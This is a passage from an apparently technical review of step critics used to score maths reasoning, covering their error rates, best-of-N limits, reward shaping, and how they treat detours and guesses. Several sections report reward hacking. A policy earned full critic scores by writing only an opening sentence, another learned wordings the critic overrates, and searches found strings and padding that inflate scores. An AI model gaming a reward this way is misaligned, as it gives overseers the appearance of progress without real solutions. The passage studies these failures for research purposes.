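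PRISM starts from the same Qwen critic and trains it to score the right step in each pair above the wrong one. The false-positive rate fell to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate, the share of right steps rejected, rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. A stricter cut-off alone would produce some of that change, but PRISM still did better in a comparison of the critics across many cut-offs on PRMBench. On ProcessBench, however, F1 rose only from 81.8 to 82.4 on the grade-school problems, and it fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. The training seems to have made the critic reject more steps without making it better at locating the first error.

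PRISM worked better than the original critic as a training reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 42.5% of grade-school problems after training against PRISM and 31.2% after training against the original critic. PRISM gave no gain on the hardest sets. The comparison leaves out the policy's score before training, so it doesn't show whether training against either critic improved the policy.

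### A ceiling on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that false positives limit what best-of-N can achieve, however large N is. In their model, a policy writes N independent solutions to a problem, the critic accepts or rejects each one, and the program picks an accepted solution at random. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the critic's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, all for complete solutions.

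Out of many solutions, a share p(1 − b) is correct and gets a yes, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and gets a yes. The chance that a random yes is correct is therefore

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

If the critic never rejects a correct solution, b is 0 and this becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Generating more solutions makes the critic more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct. That fraction therefore limits the accuracy that generating more solutions can achieve.

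If 300 of 1,000 solutions are correct, p = 0.3. A critic with a = 0.693 approves all 300 and also 485 of the 700 wrong ones, so the ceiling is 300/785, or about 0.38, which is barely better than picking at random. With a = 0.471, it approves 330 wrong ones and the ceiling is 300/630, or about 0.48. Eight attempts are enough to reach either ceiling, because a critic this lenient has a negligible chance of rejecting all eight.

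If a critic never approves a wrong solution, false negatives only increase the computation needed to find a correct one. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct and the critic rejects 90% of those. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of being both correct and approved, so 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one approved solution, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

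Agrawal and colleagues conclude that reducing false positives should come first. That is right within the limits of their proof, which treats the two errors separately. When a critic makes both, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because they reduce the share of correct solutions among those the critic accepts. With the measured false-negative rates of 4.3% and 12.7%, the two ceilings fall to about 0.37 and 0.44, so PRISM loses part of its advantage.

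These numbers are only illustrative, since 69.3% and 47.1% are error rates for steps and the formula needs rates for whole solutions. The two can differ widely because a critic that scores every step may have several chances to catch a wrong solution, and has several chances to reject a correct one by mistake. If one rejected step is enough to reject a solution and mistakes are independent, a critic with a false-negative rate of 12.7% per step would reject 74% of correct ten-step solutions, compared with 35% at a rate of 4.3%. Real mistakes probably cluster on the same difficult solutions, which would make both figures smaller.

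The theorem also assumes that attempts are independent, that N is large, that the critic approves a reasonable share of solutions and that it answers only yes or no. Real critics give graded scores, which can separate good solutions from bad ones among those approved. That may be why OpenAI's critic in 2023 kept extending its lead over majority voting up to 1,860 attempts, while the model here levels off almost immediately. Graded scores can also make results worse if the critic gives its highest scores to wrong solutions.

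### What harmless and harmful edits do to a score

Error rates on ordinary solutions don't show how a critic behaves under adversarial pressure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) increased that pressure in stages on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the Skywork critics, which come in two sizes. To score a whole solution, they used the last step's score for the Skywork critics, because those estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step score for the Qwen critic, because it looks for errors.

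They began by editing solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits, such as rephrasing a step, should not change the score. Others, such as pairing the solution with a different question, should lower it sharply. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter critics.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
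| Make terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both critics pass the tests with harmless changes, but their results on harmful changes are mixed. When the answer is to an entirely different question, the score falls by a third of the scale or less on average, and Skywork's score barely changes in response to a false assumption. The paper gives conflicting accounts of where each critic fails. Its text says that only Skywork reliably detects a swapped question, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. It is safer to conclude that neither critic is dependable than to rank them.

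Next, the team used access to the critics' internals to search for short strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They found one that lifted the smaller Skywork critic's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork critic's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly. Eight solutions is a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests this weakness varies a lot between critics. A failed search doesn't prove a critic is safe, since a better search might succeed.

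### Training on the critic's score alone

In the most important experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. The critic's score was the only reward, and the experiment involved no deliberate attack on the critic.

When a policy was trained against the smaller Skywork critic, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or roughly one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong.

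With the Qwen critic, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy wrote no solution steps, and its entire output was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A policy in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* took a similar shortcut by writing one safe step and stopping.

The two failures have different causes. Skywork's scores were inaccurate, because a good estimate of the chance of success would have stayed near zero. Qwen's critic was arguably right, because the sentence contains no error, and a critic that found errors perfectly would have scored it just as high. The fault was in the reward, which gave full marks just for the absence of mistakes, so more accurate error labels wouldn't have fixed it.

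Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork gain came from wording. They had the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam rephrased without changing the maths, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing about 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop here suggests that training had found particular wordings that the critic overrates. A critic can therefore seem unaffected by style in tests on ordinary text and still overrate certain wordings that training can find.

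The other 57% of the gain remained when the wording changed, but with accuracy this low, most of it probably reflects longer derivations or more impressive-looking methods that are still wrong, rather than better reasoning.

The paper's conclusion that current critics are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning is too broad for a study of one small policy, a few dozen problems and two families of critics. A policy that almost never solves an AIME problem gives the critic almost nothing correct to reward, so training was likely to go wrong somehow. Stronger policies have done better on easier problems. For example, training against Math-Shepherd's critic raised accuracy on MATH. The experiment does show that a critic's rising score is not by itself evidence of progress, so anyone training against a critic needs to check the answers separately.

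### What a stress test can certify

Training may expose weaknesses in a critic that ordinary tests miss, so developers would like to find them first. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) edit a correct solution so that its answer becomes wrong, then check whether the critic's score goes up. Searching only for the largest rise would keep returning similar edits, so they use quality-diversity search, which here means sorting edits into 25 categories by type and size and keeping the worst case found in each.

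On 107 grade-school problems, 44 edits raised the Qwen critic's score when they averaged its step scores, by as much as 0.294. The mechanism was padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score r, and an edit adds m steps with an average score u, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.75. Adding four harmless filler steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.85, even though the bad step is still there. The minimum stays at 0.3. When Shihab and Afrin used the minimum instead of the average, only one edit raised the score. On the harder MATH problems, 19 edits did, but by 0.02 at most. Taking the minimum doesn't fix every problem, since it is also the rule that rewarded the empty opening sentence.

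Counts like these depend heavily on how large a rise must be to qualify. The search found an edit that raised the average score on 16.8% of the problems, but the rise exceeded 0.1 on only 3.7%. A second critic's scores rose hundreds of times, but never by more than 0.005, which is too small to matter much in practice.

The paper's more lasting contribution concerns what such a search can guarantee. Suppose developers repair a critic and prove, for a share ρ of the categories, that no edit can raise the score by more than ε. Then at most 1 − ρ of the categories can have a worse weakness. The average of the worst rises across categories is also limited:

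average ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U

Here U is the largest possible rise in the remaining categories. With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and the worst possible U of 1, the average is at most 0.118.

But coverage doesn't measure the severity of the worst weakness, which may be in a category the search hasn't covered. Shihab and Afrin show this with a simulation of 576 categories whose weaknesses they knew in advance. After the search had covered 96% of the categories, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the original worst. With one category left, it was 15% as severe. Optimization against the critic will push a model toward the categories where such weaknesses remain.

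To limit the worst case, developers need to know how far any possible edit can be from one they have tested. If that distance is never more than r, and the score's rise changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

worst rise ≤ ε + L · r

Shihab and Afrin have no verified values for L or r for written reasoning. Two edits in the same category can mean different things, and new kinds of edit may fit none of the categories. Even the guarantee about averages needs a proven limit for each category, and a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove one. They therefore present their calculations for real critics as diagnostics rather than certificates.

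Further training the critic on edits already found to raise its scores reduced the number of vulnerable problems from 8 in 54 to between 2 and 4. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.33 before the training. All the training edits were padding, so the experiment doesn't show whether other types of edit would still work on the retrained critic.

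## Whether critics penalize useful detours

The Qwen critic scored useless padding too high. Critics may also make the opposite error and score useful detours too low, so that a search abandons them or a model learns not to write them. To test this, we first need to distinguish useful detours from text that looks much like them.

### Errors, dead ends, checks and wandering

All four can occur in work on the 17 problem. An error is a false step, such as adding 23 to −6 and getting 16. The writer can still learn something from a dead end, as when the one through t = 4 supplied the square root 5. A check that changes nothing might come after the answer, such as "17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1, so 17 works." Wandering is a run of true remarks that the writer never uses, for example that 23 is prime and that 1 is a perfect square.

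The table shows what a perfect critic of each type should output. The distance column assumes that steps are small, because otherwise a single step could complete the solution from any point.

| | Correctness | Value | Progress | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | Falls, by an amount that depends on the writer | Negative | Grows if the repair takes a step |
| Dead end that taught something | 1 | May dip, then ends higher than before | Positive in total | Shrinks if a later step uses the result |
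| Check that changed nothing | 1 | Unchanged | 0 | Unchanged |
| Wandering | 1 | Unchanged or slightly lower | 0 or slightly negative | Unchanged |

A perfect critic of correctness never penalizes a dead end if every statement in it is true, but it can't tell that dead end from wandering. A perfect critic of value can tell them apart, but it may score the dead end low while the writer is still in it.

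The check gets a zero because value depends on whether 17 is right, not on whether anyone knows it is. But a real critic is often unsure, so a sound check gives it a good reason to raise its score. Some training rewards assign the zero by design. For example, the reward in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above every earlier level.

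Developers have started to write such distinctions into their labels. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a language model sorts the steps of successful solutions into classes, with penalties of 0.05 for routine calculation, 0.25 for needless backtracking on correct reasoning and 0.40 for an error. *SeekJudge* (2026), which scores agents that operate a computer, treats a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result, so a detour that the agent recovers from counts as correct.

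Both judges read the finished work, but a critic that reads line 4 without line 6 can't know whether the 5 will be useful. Wandering is also hard to recognize from a single step. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 solutions to competition problems, treats a little self-correction as healthy and substantial backtracking that recurs and clusters late in the text as more concerning.

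### One detour under several scoring rules

Even a critic that predicts value perfectly can put a detour at a disadvantage. Suppose two solutions to the same problem start at value 0.4 and continue like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Direct route | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

After step 4, the detour is the better path to keep because it is more likely to end in a correct answer. Whether the program keeps it depends on how it combines the scores.

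| Rule | Detour | Direct route | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.5 | Direct route |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.116 | Direct route |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.588 | Direct route |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.7 | Detour |
| Sum of changes from 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Detour |

The critic made no mistake here, so the first three rules alone are responsible for the penalty.

In guided decoding, the detour may never reach step 4, because at step 2 the search compares its score of 0.3 with the direct route's 0.55 and keeps the direct route. Ranking by progress doesn't help, because the detour's change of −0.2 is also worse than the direct route's +0.05.

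Choosing the direct route is right if the policy will finish the solution without further selection, because the detour that climbed to 0.9 was one of the luckier completions. But guided decoding selects again at each later step. Suppose that after the 0.3, half of the possible next steps raise the value to 0.6 and half reduce it to 0, and that from 0.6, two-thirds lead to 0.9 and the rest to 0. The plain policy still succeeds 30% of the time. A search that picks the best of five candidates at both steps would reach 0.9 about 96% of the time and succeed about 87% of the time overall, compared with 70% for the direct route.

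A critic trained on ordinary rollouts predicts the chance of success without search, so it undervalues steps that are risky but easy to sort out afterwards. Beam search reduces the harm because keeping both prefixes at step 2 leaves time for the detour's score to recover.

### A reward that is neutral about detours

Potential-based reward shaping uses a critic's scores in training without changing which policy is best, even if the critic penalizes detours. "Shaping" means adding rewards to guide learning.

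Careless reward shaping can backfire. Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides how a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for getting closer to its goal but no penalty for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form that avoids this. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

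F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding F preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other added reward (apart from a simple rescaling) can make an inferior policy look best unless one assumes more about the task.

For written reasoning, the state is the prefix and the critic's score can serve as Φ. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) confirms that the method works when the potential depends on the whole history, as it does here. With γ = 1, the middle terms cancel, as they do for progress:

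total reward = outcome reward + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

All solutions to a problem start from the same state, but they can end in different ones. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One earns an outcome reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the start has a potential of 0, adding the gain in potential to the outcome reward gives totals of 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the end state with no outcome reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops.

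Applied to the two solutions, with "Finish" as the move to the end state, the shaping rewards are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Direct route | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

If both answers are right and earn 1, the rewards on each route add up to 0.6. Neither the detour's dip nor its higher score at step 4 changes its total. The rewards from step 2 onwards also add up to the same amount on both routes, 0.5, so an algorithm that credits each step with all the rewards from that step onwards would treat the two second steps alike.

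The same cancellation applies to reasoning that goes in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total reward by looping.

The guarantee holds for any bounded potential, even one from a critic that is badly biased against detours. But it covers only which policy is best, and training may stop before finding that policy. It also depends on keeping the negative rewards. If a developer replaced the −0.2 with 0 to avoid penalizing detours, a policy could collect reward by making mistakes and repairing them, much like the cyclist.

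It is just as easy to set the wrong potential for the end state. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets the potential of the question to 0, so the shaping reward for a whole solution reduces to the critic's score for the final response. This reward can favour one finished solution over another, which Grześ's condition rules out.

### Critics and corrected mistakes

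The theory shows how a scoring rule can penalize a detour even when the critic is accurate. Yang and colleagues tested whether critics also misjudge text that contains a detour. They collected two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the writer made a mistake and corrected it. They measured how often three critics judged the whole solution correct.

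| Critic | No mistakes | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

A critic that looks for errors would be right to mark down a solution that contains one, but that doesn't explain which critics' scores dropped most. The Qwen critic is the one meant to find errors, and its scores dropped least. Scores from the Math-Shepherd and Skywork critics dropped far more, even though these critics estimate the chance of success, which should be high once a writer has recovered and reached the right answer.

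Length could explain part of the drop. A solution with a mistake and a correction is likely to be longer, and Yang and colleagues do not report matching the two sets by length or difficulty. Each extra step is another chance for a critic to reject a correct solution by mistake. A critic that wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps would accept 81% of flawless seven-step solutions but only 54% of flawless 20-step ones, even without any bias against corrections.

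Yang and colleagues' own critic can credit a repair, unlike the critic in *Linking Process to Outcome*, whose score stays low after an error. Their labelling rules count a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake (error propagation) and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). The slip of 16 for 17 would still get the label 0, but its repair would get 1.

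A language model used the rules to label 1.7 million training samples. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter critic scored an F1 of 0.828 on individual steps of long solutions, against 0.768 for the best of the others. Among the older critics, Qwen's was too lenient. It approved 97% of the correct steps, but over a third of the steps it approved were wrong. Skywork's was too strict and rejected 65% of the correct steps. The test labels came from o1 and human annotators, so a critic trained on similar labels had an advantage.

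In best-of-64 selection on MATH500, the new critic picked a correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best critic. In guided decoding with eight candidates per step, the margin was only one point (75.0% against 74.0%). On the 2024 AIME, best-of-64 selection with either the new critic or Math-Shepherd's got eight of the 30 problems right.

Another experiment suggests that crediting corrections was not the main reason for the improvement. Yang and colleagues trained a critic on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first error. Its best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for the critic trained on the full labels. When they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels, the truncated version also reached 79.2%. On the AIME, seven problems were solved using the critic trained on the full labels, and five or six using the truncated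 versions. Labels after the first error therefore helped about as much as the same number of labels from additional solutions, with perhaps a small extra benefit on hard problems.

The critic's advantage over its rivals grew with the amount of reflection, from 0.4 points on grade-school problems to 8.0 on the AIME. Solutions to the AIME problems contained an average of 12.0 words such as "reconsider", compared with 2.5 for the grade-school problems. But the AIME solutions were also more than five times as long, and the problems were much harder, so any of these differences could be the cause.

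### Guiding models that already backtrack

If critics misjudge detours, guided decoding should work worse for reasoning models, which write long texts and often reconsider earlier steps. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models with four ordinary maths models. At each step, a model wrote five candidates, and the program kept the one that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored highest.

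With the critic's guidance, the four ordinary models improved on all three problem sets, by up to about 75% in relative terms. DeepSeekMath-7B rose from 36% to 48% on MATH500. The reasoning models mostly got worse, with relative losses of up to 14%. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved in a single unguided attempt, then the percentage solved with guidance.

| Reasoning model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
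|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Eight of the nine results fell, mostly by one to five points. The ninth rose by 17.5 points, so the paper's claim that the critic consistently fails to help reasoning models is too strong. In some cases there was also little to gain. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH500 with one attempt and 75% with four, so even perfect selection among four attempts would have added one point.

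To find out why the critic did badly, Dontsov and colleagues first tried to predict its score for a step from the activity in each of its layers. For ordinary solutions, activity in the early layers was almost useless for predicting the score. For reasoning models' text, activity in the second layer already predicted the score fairly well, which suggests that superficial properties of the text largely determined it.

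They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found 50 features that responded much more strongly to reasoning models' text than to ordinary solutions. Ten responded to mathematical content or how the solution was organized. The other 40 responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters.

This is evidence that the text was unfamiliar to the critic, not that the critic penalizes backtracking. Dontsov and colleagues selected the features because they distinguish two kinds of text, and text from different models differs in formatting. They didn't switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. A more direct test would be to add or remove a detour in one solution, keeping its format and length the same, and compare the scores.

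### When a later correction hides a mistake

Training labels can also overrate detours, because a wrong step gets a good label when the rollouts later correct it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* adjusts for this by having a language model judge, for each successful rollout, whether a later step explicitly revised or negated the step being labelled. If so, that rollout counts as a failure for that step.

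The researchers compared the labels with human labels from PRM800K. Ordinary hard labels had an F1 of 0.52 to 0.70, depending on which model wrote the rollouts. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, F1 rose to between 0.68 and 0.73.

They then trained critics on the labels. The last row adds a second method, which repeatedly retrains the critic and replaces labels that differ strongly from the critic's predictions.

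| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Corrected for later revisions | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Corrected, with repeated retraining | 57.4 | 75.9 |

In one example, a solution factored 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The critic trained on ordinary rollouts scored that step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with corrected labels and to 35.8 with retraining as well. The improvement in picking answers was less impressive, because a majority vote without a critic already reached 75.8%.

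This correction could itself penalize useful detours. In the 17 solution, line 4 correctly lists t = 4 as a candidate, and line 5 rejects it because 4 is even. A judge might treat line 5 as negating line 4 and change every success to a failure, which would give a correct and useful step a bad label. The paper's tests measure overall agreement with human labels and don't examine such cases separately. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, where this bias could do the most damage.

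Training without a critic makes cruder versions of both errors, because every step gets the reward for the whole response. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a model with its thinking mode off. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalized.

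### Scoring the thinking behind an answer

Many reasoning models write a long, untidy thinking text followed by a short, orderly response. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that critics are better at judging the response. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen critic scored both kinds of text from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for thinking and somewhat less for responses.

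They also used critics to select 1,000 training examples from 59,000 and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 67.8% of MATH500 when Math-Shepherd's critic chose the examples, slightly less than with a random selection (68.4%). It solved 77.0% when the large Qwen critic chose them, 77.8% when that critic read only the responses, and 78.8% when people chose them.

Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way thinking text branches, revises earlier assumptions and moves between topics. Their own critic, ReasonFlux-PRM, learns from three scores for each thinking step. Alignment measures how close the step is in meaning to a step of the final response. Coherence measures how closely the step follows from the previous one, compared with unrelated text. Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of the step's logic. A fourth score rates the whole text by how often another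 model succeeds when it follows the same general strategy.

The alignment and coherence scores seem likely to penalize detours. An abandoned attempt rarely appears in the final response, so its alignment is low, and switching to a new approach is a topic shift, which lowers coherence. The quality score is partly meant to protect such steps, and the formula gives more weight to whichever score is highest. For example, a sound but abandoned attempt that gets 0.2 for alignment, 0.1 for coherence and 0.9 for quality has a combined score of about 0.54. That is well above the plain average of 0.4 but far below the 0.9 of a step that does well on all three.

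The critic still worked well. Examples chosen by the 7-billion-parameter version raised MATH500 accuracy to 84.8%, higher than human-selected examples did. In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 89.6% accuracy when trained on a rule-based outcome reward alone and 94.8% when the critic's score was part of the reward. Zou and colleagues don't report results without the alignment or coherence score, so we can't tell whether these scores helped or hurt the critic.

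The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic also raised the same model's accuracy in that experiment, to 92.8%. A critic can therefore be unreliable on thinking text and still be useful when combined with an outcome reward. The accuracy figures also cast some doubt on the results of Dontsov and colleagues, whose similar DeepSeek model solved only 54% of MATH500 without guidance. Something in their set-up, perhaps a limit on length, may have lowered the reasoning models' accuracy even before a critic was used.

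### What detours are worth

How much a penalty on detours matters depends on what the policy would lose by avoiding them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this loss for one type of detour. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, used a language model to find every point where a solution proposed an answer, and studied the text after the first proposed answer.

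More than 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. They made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones. For these models, a critic that discouraged further checking would shorten the text considerably and lower accuracy slightly.

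Some detours may still be necessary, because the count starts at the first proposed answer and leaves out every failed approach before it. In the 17 solution, the failed trial of 3 in line 3 would count as ordinary forward reasoning. The proposal of t = 4 might count as a first answer, which would make the move to 17 one of the rare corrections.

Checks that change nothing may also be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues cut off successful solutions at different points, from just after the first proposed answer to just after the sixth, and had the original model write a conclusion. They then trained two smaller models on equal amounts of text. Training on the longest versions gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer texts exposed the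 models to more ways to approach a problem.

Other studies find more benefit from changing course. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through internal activity instead of text. On multiple-choice questions, the models settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the models seem to reject superficially attractive answers. However, the link between switching and accuracy is a correlation, and only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

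*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) improved accuracy by training models to replace superficial second thoughts with ones that correct errors. It also warns that this training can make a model overcautious, so that it tries to correct valid steps.

The fairest comparison gives backtracking and its alternatives the same amount of computation. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* with two games, CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, and Sudoku, with only about 20 of the 81 cells given. For each game, they trained one small model on full search records, including failures, and another only on correct paths, much as NanoProof trains on shortened proofs. At test time, the second model made many independent attempts, and a program identified any correct answers.

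Backtracking did worse than independent attempts at CountDown but better at Sudoku. In CountDown, the backtracking model had learned to imitate an inefficient search, while the other model found better strategies of its own. Writing out every move also seemed to stop the backtracking model from planning ahead silently. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the training records, backtracking did about as well as independent attempts.

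With reinforcement learning, the backtracking model then improved at every amount of computation tested and discovered search strategies that were not in its training data. The other model got better at single attempts but gained less from making many. If the same is true of language models, a critic that discourages backtracking early in training could remove behavior that looks wasteful at first but would have become useful with later training.

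## Whether critics reward premature confidence

A model that learns to avoid detours may also learn to commit too soon. Premature commitment can take different forms, and the 17 problem shows that each can occur without the others.

A writer can assert a step without support. After line 2, which gives (t + 1)² ≡ 2, the line "The square roots of 2 are 5 and 18" is true, but no calculation backs it up. Its wording is plain, and the writer hasn't yet chosen an answer. A writer can also settle on an answer early. Someone who had seen 17 in an answer key could still justify every step of a full derivation, although the derivation played no part in the choice. Finally, a writer can use confident wording, as in "Clearly, 25 ≡ 2", for a step that is easy to verify and leaves the answer open.

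### Why an accurate critic rewards a lucky guess

The guess "The answer is 17", written after line 1, has a value of 1, so a perfect value critic must score it 1. GPT-4 solved this problem in 5.8% of its attempts, so under that policy the guess makes progress of about 0.94 in one line. A careful derivation makes the same total progress over seven lines. Neither value nor progress rewards the derivation for supporting its answer.

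How much harm a critic does by rewarding lucky guesses depends on how it is used. In best-of-N, a perfect value critic scores a lucky guess and a sound derivation equally, so the user gets a right answer but perhaps no reason to believe it. In training, the average reward for guessing equals the rate at which guesses are right. On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so training favours deriving the answer if the policy's derivations succeed 60% of the time, but guessing if they succeed only 20% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that are too hard for the policy to solve but easy to guess.

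Checking only outcomes may encourage wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, a related problem that *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives as a reason for using step critics. But rollout labels have the same problem, because they too depend only on final answers. If the unsupported line about 5 and 18 helps rollouts reach 17, it gets a good label.

A critic that scores correctness can avoid this if its rules require each step to be supported. It would then reject the guess of 17 just as it rejects a guess of 1. This protection weakens if the labelling rules are lenient or if the critic drifts towards judging the final answer.

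A formal proof state doesn't depend on such rules. In Lean, a guess looks like this:

```
example : ∃ t : Nat, t < 23 ∧ t % 2 = 1 ∧ t * (t + 2) % 23 = 1 := by
  refine ⟨17, ?_⟩
  decide
```

The second line proposes 17, so the new goal in Lean is to show that 17 meets all three conditions. The theorem isn't proved until `decide` does the calculation. If the writer had proposed 1, the last condition would be false and no tactic could close the goal. A prover's critic may reasonably score the state after `refine` high, since 17 was a useful guess and only a calculation remains, but a high score doesn't prove the theorem.

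### Plausible guesses that are wrong

Real critics don't have access to the correct answer, so they also reward wrong guesses that look right. Two signs of this are their high false-positive rates on wrong steps and their overestimates of how often unfinished work will succeed.

*Know What You Don't Know* measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Six language models each wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers estimated the true value of every prefix from eight rollouts. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped prefixes with similar scores, took the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with the same critic and prefixes. The ranges below cover the six models that wrote the solutions.

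| Study and problems | Error as released | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| *Know What You Don't Know*, MATH | 0.10–0.28 | 0.09–0.15 |
| *Know What You Don't Know*, AIME | 0.24–0.51 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, MATH | 0.17–0.44 | 0.03–0.24 |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME | 0.56–0.77 | 0.09–0.42 |

An error of 0.5 means that scores miss the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. On the AIME, overestimates accounted for at least 96% of the squared error in both studies. The size of the error differs a lot between the two studies, though they should be measuring nearly the same thing, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

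The 2025 paper says the overestimates are worst for weak models and hard problems. Its MATH results fit that description, but on the AIME the calibration error was largest for the two DeepSeek reasoning models and smallest for the weakest model, a one-billion-parameter Llama. Ma and colleagues also found the largest errors for the two DeepSeek models. Perhaps the reasoning models' failed attempts look more convincing, but neither experiment tests this.

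Some of these errors don't come from wrong guesses. The critic has no information about which model will finish the solution, and because the Qwen critic mainly checks for mistakes, it may correctly give a high score to an opening without any, even if the model writing the solution will probably fail later.

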